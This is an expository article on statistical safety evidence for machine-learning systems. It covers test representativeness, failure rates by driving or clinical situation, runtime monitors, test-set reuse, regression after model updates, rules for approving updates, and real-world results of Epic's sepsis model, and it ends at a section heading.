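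The test also has to include enough examples of every situation that occurs in use. Suppose the developers tested 1,000 images and found 9 misses among 900 day images and 8 among 100 night images. To match the company's driving, each night image needs a weight of 4 and each day image a weight of 2/3. The result then depends mostly on the eight night misses, and its margin of error is as wide as that from about 300 images collected in the right proportions. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) warns that weighting can make results worse when the weights are very large or uneven. Developers therefore have to recalculate the confidence bound after reweighting.

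They also need to know the mix, and a new product has few usage records. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) proposes a way to use a short log without committing to one prior guess about the mix. The assessor decides only how many observations the guess counts as, and considers every guess of that weight. Suppose the delivery company has logged 50 stop signs, 20 of them at night, and a guess counts as two observations. The estimated night share then lies between 20/52 and 22/52, or 38% and 42%. That range reflects only the choice of guess. Chance adds much more uncertainty, since 20 out of 50 is compatible with a true share from about 26% to 55%, and so with a miss rate between 2.8% and 4.9%. A cautious developer would use the higher figure. The log has to count stop signs rather than hours of driving, because a van on a motorway at night passes none.

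### Measuring how representative a test is

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to show that their data follow the distribution specified for the operating environment, but sets no threshold for how close the match must be. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) looked for a suitable measure, using nearly two million rows of data from simulated encounters between aircraft. Height differences between two aircraft spanned 93% of the permitted range, and about 90% of the 100 bins into which the researchers divided that range contained data. However, the proportions were wrong, because most of the values lay within 500 feet of zero, while the intended distribution spread out to 2,800 feet in both directions.

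The chi-squared test, which EASA's guidance suggests for such comparisons, did not help. With so much data it detects trivial differences, and it rejected even a variable that matched its target almost perfectly. Stefani and colleagues turned to measures of how large the mismatch is. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_k w_k \ln\frac{w_k}{v_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the intended share of situation $k$ and $v_k$ its share in the data. It is zero for a perfect match. The height differences scored 1.04, and the researchers treat anything above 0.5 as a failure. A test set with 10% night images for a company that needs 40% would score 0.31, which they call poor.

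They chose these thresholds themselves and based the intended distributions on expert judgement. They acknowledge that real encounters cluster at small height differences, so part of the mismatch may come from an inaccurate intended distribution. They also compare one variable at a time and leave combinations to a separate check. A test set could have the right shares of night and rain images but no rainy nights, and this comparison would not reveal the gap.

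Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, compare whole combinations of conditions, such as an urban road at night in bad weather. One of their measures is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |v_k - w_k|.$$

They report it as a range because nobody knows the exact mix in use. For the stop-sign detector, $D$ is half of 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.3. The miss rate cannot change by more than $D$ times the gap between the best and worst situations. Here the limit is 0.3 × 7 percentage points, or 2.1 points, which equals the rise from 1.7% to 3.8%.

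The distance between the test data and real use indicates little about risk unless the detector's failure rate differs between situations. A detector that worked equally well by day and night would be unaffected by a distance of 0.3. In Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' worked example, which uses synthetic data, the distance is at most 0.0045, and they call the test set highly representative. But if a detector always failed in one rare situation and never in the others, even that distance could add 0.0045 to its failure rate, more than twice Kläs and colleagues' limit of 0.002 for missed stop signs.

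### Failure rates for each situation

Developers need to know how well the model does in each situation. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a method that divides the operating environment into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keeps a running estimate of the failure rate in each. The method also estimates how often each situation occurs, and combines the two estimates into an overall failure rate. If a car's detector fails when the estimated probability of fog is 80%, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for fog and 0.2 to the records for other situations.

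Herd and colleagues tried it on a detector that finds people in street scenes.

| Situation | People in the images | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

The overall figure hides the poor result in fog. CUBICS puts the share of people found there at 25% instead of 23%, because its starting assumption adds one success and one failure to the count. If the 22 cases were independent, the true share could lie between about 8% and 45%, so the weakness is probably real but its size is uncertain. Several of the 22 people may have been in the same picture, which would make the evidence weaker. The detector missed the only case of a truck on a foggy night, but CUBICS puts the share found at 33%, almost entirely because of the starting assumption.

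The method depends on recognising the situation correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved results from clear days into the record for fog, the detector appeared to do better in fog than it really did. They also took the mix of situations from the same images as the failure rates, so the combined estimate matches the overall share of 65%. The experiment shows that the method can find situations in which the detector does poorly, but it does not test whether the method predicts performance when the mix of situations changes.

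Herd and colleagues assume that the failure rate within a situation stays constant and that the list of situations is complete. They also warn that the number of situations grows quickly. Ten conditions with three values each would give 59,049 situations, most without test images. Failure-mode analysis helps keep the list short. An analyst who has written down why the X-ray tool might miss a collapsed lung would separate patients by position and by whether they have a chest drain, and could leave out most other divisions until there was a reason to add them.

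### A combined bound for the stop-sign detector

Even a well-weighted test covers only the conditions the developers included. Kläs and colleagues add the other sources of error to the calculation one at a time. Their stop-sign detector is meant for public roads in Germany and has a limit of 0.002 for misses without a warning, at 99.99% confidence. Let $t$ be the upper bound on the miss rate that the test supports at that confidence level.

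*Testing alone.* If nobody uses the detector outside Germany and nothing on the roads changes, the requirement is $t \le 0.002$. By the binomial bound, the detector must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 stop signs.

*Out-of-scope use.* In practice, a driver may cross into France, or Germany may introduce a new design of stop sign. Let $q$ be the share of stop signs that the car meets outside the detector's scope. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector always fails there. The requirement becomes

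$$t(1-q) + q \le 0.002.$$

With $q = 0.0005$, $t$ may be at most 0.0015, which allows only about 105 misses in 100,000. One out-of-scope sign in 2,000 uses up a quarter of the limit. At $q = 0.001$, $t$ may be at most 0.001, and at $q = 0.002$ no test result is good enough. Developers can estimate $q$ from records of where cars have been driven and how often signs have changed. Because $q$ grows over time as new signs, buildings and vehicles appear, the safety claim needs an expiry date even if the software doesn't change.

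*A runtime monitor.* During operation, a monitor can mark doubtful answers, so that the car slows down, switches to a simpler but proven algorithm or asks the driver to take over. To find out how many misses the monitor catches, the developers run it on the test images that the detector got wrong. In the example there are about 200, and the monitor marks 85 of them. That is 42.5%, but at 99.99% confidence it supports a claim of only about 30%. Writing $d$ for this lower bound gives

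$$t(1-q-d) + q \le 0.002,$$

and $t$ may now be as high as 0.0021. A better detector makes its monitor harder to assess, because it leaves fewer misses to test the monitor on. If there were only 20 and the monitor caught 8, the developers could claim no more than about 8%. The formula also ignores false warnings. A monitor that marked every answer as doubtful would catch every miss, and the detector would be useless.

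*Location checks.* Suppose half of the out-of-scope signs are outside Germany, and the car's satellite positioning recognises 99% of those cases. The check then catches a share $g = 0.495$ of all out-of-scope signs, and the requirement is

$$t(1-q-d) + q(1-g) \le 0.002.$$

This raises the highest permitted $t$ to 0.0025.

So far the calculation has treated every test label as correct. Suppose one label in 1,000 is wrong. In the worst case, each wrong label hides a miss, because the person labelling the image made the same mistake as the detector. Kläs and colleagues therefore subtract 0.001 from each allowance.

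| Included in the calculation | Highest test bound | With label errors of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Runtime monitor as well | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Location checks as well | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

With testing alone, the detector must now miss fewer than 64 signs in 100,000, where the limit was previously 149. Label errors lower this limit twice as much as out-of-scope use does, so correcting labels may be a cheaper way to meet the target than improving the detector. Developers can estimate the number of wrong labels by having several people label the same images, but this does not reveal mistakes that all of them make, such as overlooking a sign behind a branch.

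### Checking the derivation

The last entry in the table depends on five estimates: the test bound, the out-of-scope share, the monitor's catch rate, the location check and the label-error rate. The chances of error add up, as they did when the hospitals tested ten failure modes, so 99.99% confidence in each estimate guarantees only 99.95% confidence in the combined claim. To guarantee 99.99% for the combined claim, the developers would need 99.998% confidence in each estimate.

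That remedy works for estimates that come from samples, but the out-of-scope share comes partly from experts. Kläs and colleagues ask these experts to be pessimistic enough for the stated confidence level. Nobody has a record of 10,000 similar judgements showing that experts are wrong only once, so the 99.99% is much less certain for this estimate than for a count of misses.

The formula also leaves out a small term. The monitor's catch rate applies only to signs within the scope, so the factor after $t$ should be

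$$(1-q)(1-d) = 1 - q - d + qd.$$

Kläs and colleagues leave out the term $qd$, so their calculated risk is slightly too low. In the example it is too low by $t\,q\,d$, about 0.0000003, which is negligible compared with a limit of 0.002.

The treatment of label errors matters more. Subtracting 0.001 from the allowances that include the monitor is correct only if the monitor also catches 30% of the misses that wrong labels hide. But the developers measured its catch rate on misses that the labels revealed, and an image that misled both a person and the detector may well mislead the monitor too. If the monitor catches none of the hidden misses, the allowance with the monitor falls from 0.0011 to 0.0007, and the one that also includes location checks falls from 0.0015 to 0.0011.

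The calculation also has no term for a change in the mix of driving conditions, which could have a larger effect than all the others. Kläs and colleagues list representative test data among the assumptions that need evidence, but they calculate the effect of label errors only. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of stop signs by day and 0.8% at night, a tenth of the rates at the start of this section. Going from 10% to 40% night driving would raise its miss rate from 0.0017 to 0.0038, nearly twice the limit. Developers can allow for this by testing day and night separately and calculating $t$ for the worst mix they think plausible.

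### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers can quantify the effect of the location check because it looks for one known problem, and they can find out how often cars cross the border and how often satellite positioning fails. More advanced detectors are designed to flag any input that differs from the training or test data, whatever the reason. Developers can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm on ordinary German roads, but not what share of unfamiliar inputs it catches, because they have no representative sample of those inputs. A detector that flags 99% of foreign stop signs might flag none of the new German ones. Kläs and colleagues recommend using such detectors as a last line of defence but not counting any benefit from them in the calculation.

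SafeML, first published in 2020, is one of the better-known methods. It measures the statistical distance between the inputs a model receives in use and the data it was trained on, and a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning cites it. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a model that reads German speed-limit signs for a line of automated vehicles following a human driver. When the model assigns a sign to a class, a SafeML monitor compares the image's red, green and blue values with those of the training images in that class, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. The monitor then estimates how often a random sample of training data would be at least as far away. If that estimate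 is 1% or less for any of the three colours, the monitor marks the reading as unreliable, and the vehicle is likely to fall back on simpler cruise control.

Arshadizadeh and colleagues examined two misread signs in detail, one of them in a dark, partly obscured image, and the monitor flagged both. In a further table of ten cases it flagged eight, although the model had read two of those eight correctly. They regard such false alarms as harmless because the fallback is safe, and they acknowledge that the monitor also missed some failures. Ten cases, chosen mainly from known errors, cannot show how often the monitor would flag correct readings on an ordinary drive. A single photograph usually has a narrower range of colours than thousands of training images taken together, so it may look unusual even when the model reads it correctly.

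SafeML does not set the threshold above which a distance is too large. *Keep your Distance* (2022) proposed a systematic way to set one, and used power analysis to work out how many inputs the monitor needs to detect a change reliably. For the delivery company, about 20 stop signs would usually be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 40% in the share that were in the dark, but detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 2,000. A monitor that needs many images can warn the company that its driving no longer matches the test data, but the warning comes too late for the first signs the detector misses. According to *Q-SafeML* (2025), choosing the threshold remains difficult.

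A distance also describes the inputs, not the errors. Snow on the verge may change every image without affecting the detector, while a small sticker on a sign may hardly change the distance and still cause a miss. A large distance is most reliably used as a reason to act. The car can slow down, or the developers can collect and label new images and reweight the test. The developers could still claim credit for SafeML as a monitor for failures within the scope, because they have a sample of those failures. They would run it on the detector's misses in a representative test, as with the monitor that caught 85 of 200, and use the resulting lower bound for $d$.

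For inputs outside the scope, developers can claim more for simple checks on named conditions. Pai makes the surrounding system responsible for passing on only inputs from the environment the model was built for, and failure-mode analysis can identify what that system has to check. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for a self-parking car. They use a fault tree to trace the causes of a hazard, a collision with a pedestrian the detector missed, to conditions that sensors can measure, including fog, rain, light, sun angle and the car's speed. While the car is moving, a monitor uses these measurements to estimate how far to trust the detector.

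The monitor also needs limits for each condition, and Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance let a program learn some of them from simulated drives. One learned rule puts speeds above about 44 km/h out of scope. Another puts speeds above about 57 km/h in scope in the same light and fog, if there is little rain. The two rules contradict each other, and both speeds are strange for a car park. Fault-tree analysis can identify which conditions to measure, but someone still has to check the limits before they are used in a car.

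## Evidence after the application is changed

Before the sale, the developers of the X-ray tool revise versions that fail the hospitals' test. Afterwards, they retrain the model on new X-rays or adapt it to new machines. A test result describes only the version tested, so after each change someone has to decide how much of the old evidence still counts.

### Testing version after version

Suppose the developers make twenty versions, each of which misses slightly more than 5% of collapsed lungs in untreated patients. Each version has about a 5% chance of wrongly passing its test. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

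$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

The developers then offer the hospitals the version that passed. Its test record looks just like that of a tool that passed at the first attempt, so an assessor needs to know how many versions failed before it.

The hospitals can allow for this by testing each version at 99.75% confidence, which takes 117 cases without a miss instead of 59. If they also use new cases for every version, they need 2,340 untreated collapsed lungs, which would take nearly five years to collect. Running every version on the same test set takes far fewer cases, but then the results of earlier versions influence the design of later ones. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this problem *adaptive overfitting*. In the simplest case, the developers look at the X-rays the tool missed and add similar ones to the training data. The next version may then do better on the test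 set than on new patients.

A developer who sees only overall scores can still learn a lot about a test set. Suppose the set has 1,000 images, half of them showing the condition, and a developer submits 1,000 programs that guess at random. The best of them scores about 55% by luck. The developer then reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and takes the majority answer of all 1,000 for each image. These majority answers are about 79% correct on the test set, but the same method is right only half the time on new images.

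*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives sample sizes for this problem. Let $T$ be the number of versions, $\varepsilon$ the largest acceptable error in a measured score, and $\delta$ the acceptable chance that any score is further off. If the developers fix all $T$ versions before the first test, one test set is enough for all of them when its size is

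$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, testing one version takes 738 cases, and testing twenty versions on the same cases takes 1,337. The formula is no longer valid if the developers use one version's results to design the next. Testing each version on new data restores the guarantee, but twenty versions then require about 26,700 cases in total.

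### Protecting the test set

The hospitals can avoid most of that cost by withholding the test images from the developers and telling them only whether each version passed. As long as every version fails, the developers submit the same versions they would have submitted if they had expected twenty failures from the start. They therefore cannot use the results to tailor the tool to the test images, and one set of 117 cases is enough for twenty attempts. Testing has to stop at the first pass, and later updates need a new set. A tool with 99% sensitivity has only a 31% chance of passing this stricter test, so the hospitals may again prefer to collect more cases and allow some misses.

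Developers who need more detailed feedback can use Thresholdout, an algorithm from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). It compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the test data. If the two are close, it reports the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. Otherwise it reports the test score with random noise added. In the paper's experiment, an analyst used the same test data to choose promising variables and to evaluate the classifier built from them. The resulting score was too high with an ordinary test set, but not with Thresholdout. Cross-validation would not have helped, because the same data would still have been used for both steps.

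*Dive into Deep Learning* recommends a simpler routine for a series of tests, in which developers keep several test sets and use each for one round. After each round, they can use the old set for tuning.

### How much reuse matters in practice

Researchers have used some image-recognition benchmarks for years, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) estimates that they have checked models against the same test data thousands of times. To measure the effect of this reuse, other researchers followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two of these benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Models generally scored lower on the new images, but *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that reuse explained little or none of the drop. Models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, even though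 the newest models had the most opportunity to adapt to the old set. A new test set for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, showed no overfitting.

One explanation is that successive models make similar errors. Twenty nearly identical versions of the X-ray tool would pass or fail together on the same test set, so the chance of a wrong pass would stay near 5% instead of rising to 64%. Overfitting is also harder when a model chooses among many possible answers, or when developers only check whether each model beats the previous best.

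The benchmark results are weak reassurance for the hospitals because the X-ray tool has only two possible answers and its test set may contain 59 collapsed lungs, whereas those benchmarks have thousands of test images. The results also mainly concern the ranking of models, which can stay the same even if every score drops, but a safety target is an absolute level. If a tool's sensitivity falls from 97% on the old test set to 93% on new patients, it misses the target whether or not reuse was the cause.

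### A better average with new failures

Suppose the developers retrain the tool with more X-rays of patients lying down. The first hospital then runs the old and new versions on a year's X-rays of collapsed lungs, none of which the developers used for training.

| | Upright | Lying down | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Missed by the old version | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Of these, found by the new version | 3 | 13 | 16 |
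| Found by the old version, missed by the new | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Missed by the new version | 14 | 4 | 18 |

Sensitivity rises from 88% to 91%, but the new version misses ten collapsed lungs that the old one found. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such cases *negative flips*, and calls errors that an update corrects *positive flips*. As shares of all cases, they account for the change in the miss rate:

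$$m_{\text{new}} = m_{\text{old}} + \text{negative flips} - \text{positive flips} = 12\% + 5\% - 8\% = 9\%.$$

The update can still increase harm. Suppose 4% of missed upright patients come to serious harm, because many have already gone home, but only 1.1% of missed patients who are lying down do, because intensive-care nurses are watching them. Serious harms from misses then rise from 0.5 to 0.6 a year, although the tool misses a quarter fewer cases, so the first hospital should be wary of the update. The second hospital, where 120 of the 200 patients are lying down, has good reason to adopt it, because it cuts misses there from 52 to 19 and serious harms from 0.7 to 0.4.

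Some of these flips may be due to chance. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) reports that there can be many negative flips between two models that differ only in the random numbers used to start training. To estimate how many flips arise this way, the developers can retrain the old version on its old data. In the table, the improvement for patients lying down (13 corrected, 1 newly missed) is very unlikely to be luck. For upright patients, a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 about 15% of the time, so the first hospital needs more upright cases before it can be sure that the update made things worse.

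To find cases that the old version caught but the new one misses, a hospital can run both versions on all its recent X-rays. Radiologists then need to recheck only the X-rays that the old version flags and the new one does not, because no others can contain a newly missed case.

New errors are also harder for people to catch. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* describes a measure called backward error compatibility, the share of a new model's errors that the old model also made. Here it is 8 out of 18, or 44%. Ward doctors may have learned to distrust a missing flag when the patient is lying down, but more than half of the new version's misses are cases that the old version flagged.

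Developers can reduce negative flips by giving extra weight in training to examples that the old model got right, or by letting several models vote. Negative flips are common when developers retrain on old and new data together, and *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reduces them by blending the old model's internal weights with the new one's. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found negative flips across text-classification tasks and describes checking for them as slow work that often overshadows an update's benefits. An update can also make a model less robust. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) covers inputs that the old model classified correctly despite small, deliberate alterations, but that the new model misclassifies after the same kind of alteration.

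A low rate of negative flips isn't enough to show that the changed application is still tolerably safe, because the rate counts every flip equally, as accuracy does with errors. The hospitals need the number of negative flips for each failure mode, and the worksheet provides the groups to compare.

### What each change reopens in the worksheet

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats the safety argument for an automated vehicle as something the vehicle's makers maintain through future releases. This means they have to decide after each change which entries in the failure-mode analysis are still valid.

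| Change to the X-ray tool | What the team reopens | What usually still holds |
|---|---|---|
| A higher threshold for flags | Occurrence of misses and false flags | The model's scores on stored images, from which developers can recalculate both rates |
| Retraining on more X-rays | Occurrence of every wrong output; the rows for data collection, labelling and training | Effects and severity |
| A new make of X-ray machine | Causes in the image and its transfer; occurrence on that machine | Results on the old machines |
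| Flags on ward screens | Effects, detection and misuse | Tests of the software alone |
| Use on children | The function, then every column | Very little |

Showing flags on ward screens does not change the software's results, so a developer who only reruns the accuracy tests would miss the added risk of a mistaken all-clear.

Controls can also become less effective when the model changes. The stop-sign detector's runtime monitor marked 85 of 200 misses as doubtful. If an update corrected 100 of the misses, including 80 that the monitor had marked, the monitor would mark only 5 of the remaining 100. Total misses would halve, but the dangerous, unmarked ones would fall only from 115 to 95. Developers therefore have to measure the monitor's catch rate again after each retraining, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

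### Carrying evidence over to a new setting

Moving an unchanged application to new conditions also puts its old record in doubt. Assessors often either count the whole record or discard it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose an approach between these two. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, which calculates the lowest confidence consistent with what an assessor believes.

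In their example, a driverless car has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of driving scenarios in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% sure that the car's failure rate is no higher in summer. The assessor is also 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The assessor needs to support the claim that it fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

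According to the paper, 200 summer scenarios without a failure give 84.4% confidence in this claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have the same effect, so one summer scenario is worth roughly eight winter ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also report that as the winter record grows, confidence levels off at a value that depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, so extra winter driving cannot replace summer driving indefinitely.

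The method is meant to give a lower bound, but these percentages are too high to be one. The starting beliefs in the next table meet all the assessor's conditions.

| Probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | The same |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

With these beliefs, 200 summer scenarios give 82.7% confidence, and the 1,000 winter scenarios raise it only to 84.7%. Confidence falls to about 76% after 10,000 winter scenarios, because a long run without failure makes it increasingly likely that the car is perfect in winter and too dangerous in summer. The exchange rate of eight to one is therefore only a rough illustration. An assessor can still give old evidence partial credit, but should recalculate the bound before relying on it.

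### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car itself fixed and leave software updates to future work. Zhao and colleagues had already applied similar reasoning to updates in 2020. In their example, the old version of a driverless car has covered $n_A$ miles without a death and the new version $n_B$. As before, $\theta$ is the initial confidence that the old version meets its developers' goal $\varepsilon$, and $b$ is the human death rate. The assessor is also sure, with probability $\varphi$, that the new version is no worse than the old. If a car could in principle be perfect, the lowest confidence that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers is

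$$c=\frac{(\theta+\varphi-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}}{(\theta+\varphi-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\theta)(1-b)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\varphi)(1-b)^{n_B}}.$$

The last term covers the possibility that the old version was perfect and the update made it imperfect. Only miles driven by the new version are evidence against this possibility, so the term contains $n_B$ but not $n_A$.

The table shows how much new evidence gives 95% confidence when $\theta$ is 90%. The old car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the old X-ray tool has detected 25 collapsed lungs without a miss. Each record was just enough to give 95% confidence in the old version. The X-ray column uses the same formula, with a goal of 2% misses and a limit of 5%.

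| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles without a death | New collapsed lungs without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 10 |
| 80% | 170 million | 75 |

Even a 1% doubt about the update requires 19 million miles of driving. At 80% confidence in the update, the new version needs far more driving than the old one did, because the assessor had direct grounds for trusting the old version but can judge the new one only by comparison with it. In the worst case, the 10% doubt about the old version and the 20% doubt about the update add up, leaving 70% confidence that the new version meets the goal. Zhao and colleagues advise against simply discarding the old evidence, though they think it useful to see what the result would be without it.

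A longer record for the old version helps only up to a point. With 99% confidence in the update, about 93 million miles on the old version would make new driving unnecessary, but beyond about 14 billion miles the formula would require new driving again. As with the winter record, such a long run suggests that the old version was nearly perfect, and the assessor had allowed that the update might be worse.

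The argument therefore depends on $\varphi$, which needs its own evidence. An obvious source is a case-by-case comparison of the old and new versions. An update that fixed sixteen misses and caused no new ones would support a high value of $\varphi$, but the retrained X-ray tool, with nine new misses among upright patients, would not. Salako and Muhammad cite a 2024 paper from the same school that starts from prior confidence that a system is free of faults, which few assessors could justify for a learned model.

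### How regulators handle updates

A medical device manufacturer can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also covers labelling, quality-system duties and the cases in which a modification still needs a new submission.

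A plan for the X-ray tool might allow retraining twice a year for the same machines, patients and purpose. Each new version would have to miss at most five of 208 new untreated cases and show no increase in misses for any failure mode on the worksheet. The five hospitals can collect that many cases in five months. The plan would not cover use on children.

A plan that fixes the rules for updates in advance also sets up a series of tests. Ten updates in five years give unsafe versions ten chances to pass by luck, so the plan should limit the chance that any unsafe version passes across the whole series.

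Small losses can also accumulate. If each version only has to come within one percentage point of its predecessor, sensitivity could fall from 97% to 87% over ten updates. A fixed target prevents this, and so does comparing every version with the original.

Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) report in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the UN rules on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, are based on the assumption that the driving software will not learn inside the vehicle in a way that changes its driving in real time. They describe this as a prohibition on self-modifying AI. Manufacturers can still retrain a model centrally and send the new version to their cars, and they must maintain processes for software updates.

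This limit keeps every car on a common version, so all the fleet's miles count towards one claim. If 1,000 cars each learned from their own journeys, they would become 1,000 different systems, and a million miles driven by the fleet would provide only about 1,000 miles of evidence for each. The disadvantage of a common version is that a car that misreads a local sign will keep misreading it until the next update.

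It is less clear how large an update can be before a manufacturer needs a new approval. The UN forum's earlier guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), recommends that updates to AI functions not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. "Significantly" needs a definition, because a retrained detector may have the same function and average performance as its predecessor and still fail on different signs. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group on automated driving still listed "system updates and thresholds" as further work in May 2026.

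Changes of setting raise a similar difficulty. In comments on the draft rules, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's association, complained that it was unclear how manufacturers should manage changes to the operating environment after certification, especially since conditions vary so much across the United States. A company whose vehicles have driven safely in a dry city and that wants to add a snowy one could calculate how much weight to give its earlier miles as evidence, but it would still need an authority to accept the beliefs that go into the calculation.

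## What records from real use have shown

Before release, developers use test results and failure-mode analyses to predict how an application will behave. Some data-driven applications in medicine and driving have been in use long enough for researchers to check such predictions against records.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

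*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that the model had an AUC of only 0.63 when tested on 38,455 stays in the University of Michigan's hospital system. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. An early warning could most help patients whom doctors would otherwise treat too late, but the model identified only 183 of them.

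Much of the gap came from how Epic labeled sepsis. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little clinical value. The step added to ML FMEA in 2026, on how developers construct the ground truth, is meant to catch this kind of failure before release.

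*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, in Healthcare IT News, quotes Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it reduces false alarms. A higher threshold would also miss more cases, and it could not raise the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

Tests at other hospitals gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies and reports an AUC of 0.65.

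### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients, and reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
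|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the results supported the developer's figures. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. But a threshold copied from another hospital could be badly wrong, since Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught at 37.

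The last row of the table matters most for safety. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. Counting Michigan's excluded patients as missed lowers the share of sepsis cases the model caught there from 60% to 42%.

Using the tool can also distort its evaluation. The study recognised sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, and an alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, so an alert can be counted as correct partly because of the orders it prompted. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which is some reassurance, though all four systems had already been using alerts from the old version.

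In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running the new version at a Massachusetts hospital group without showing staff the scores. Its AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. The patients behind the 0.89 figure included many emergency patients who soon went home and were easy to tell apart from the seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

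### A trial with a margin set in advance

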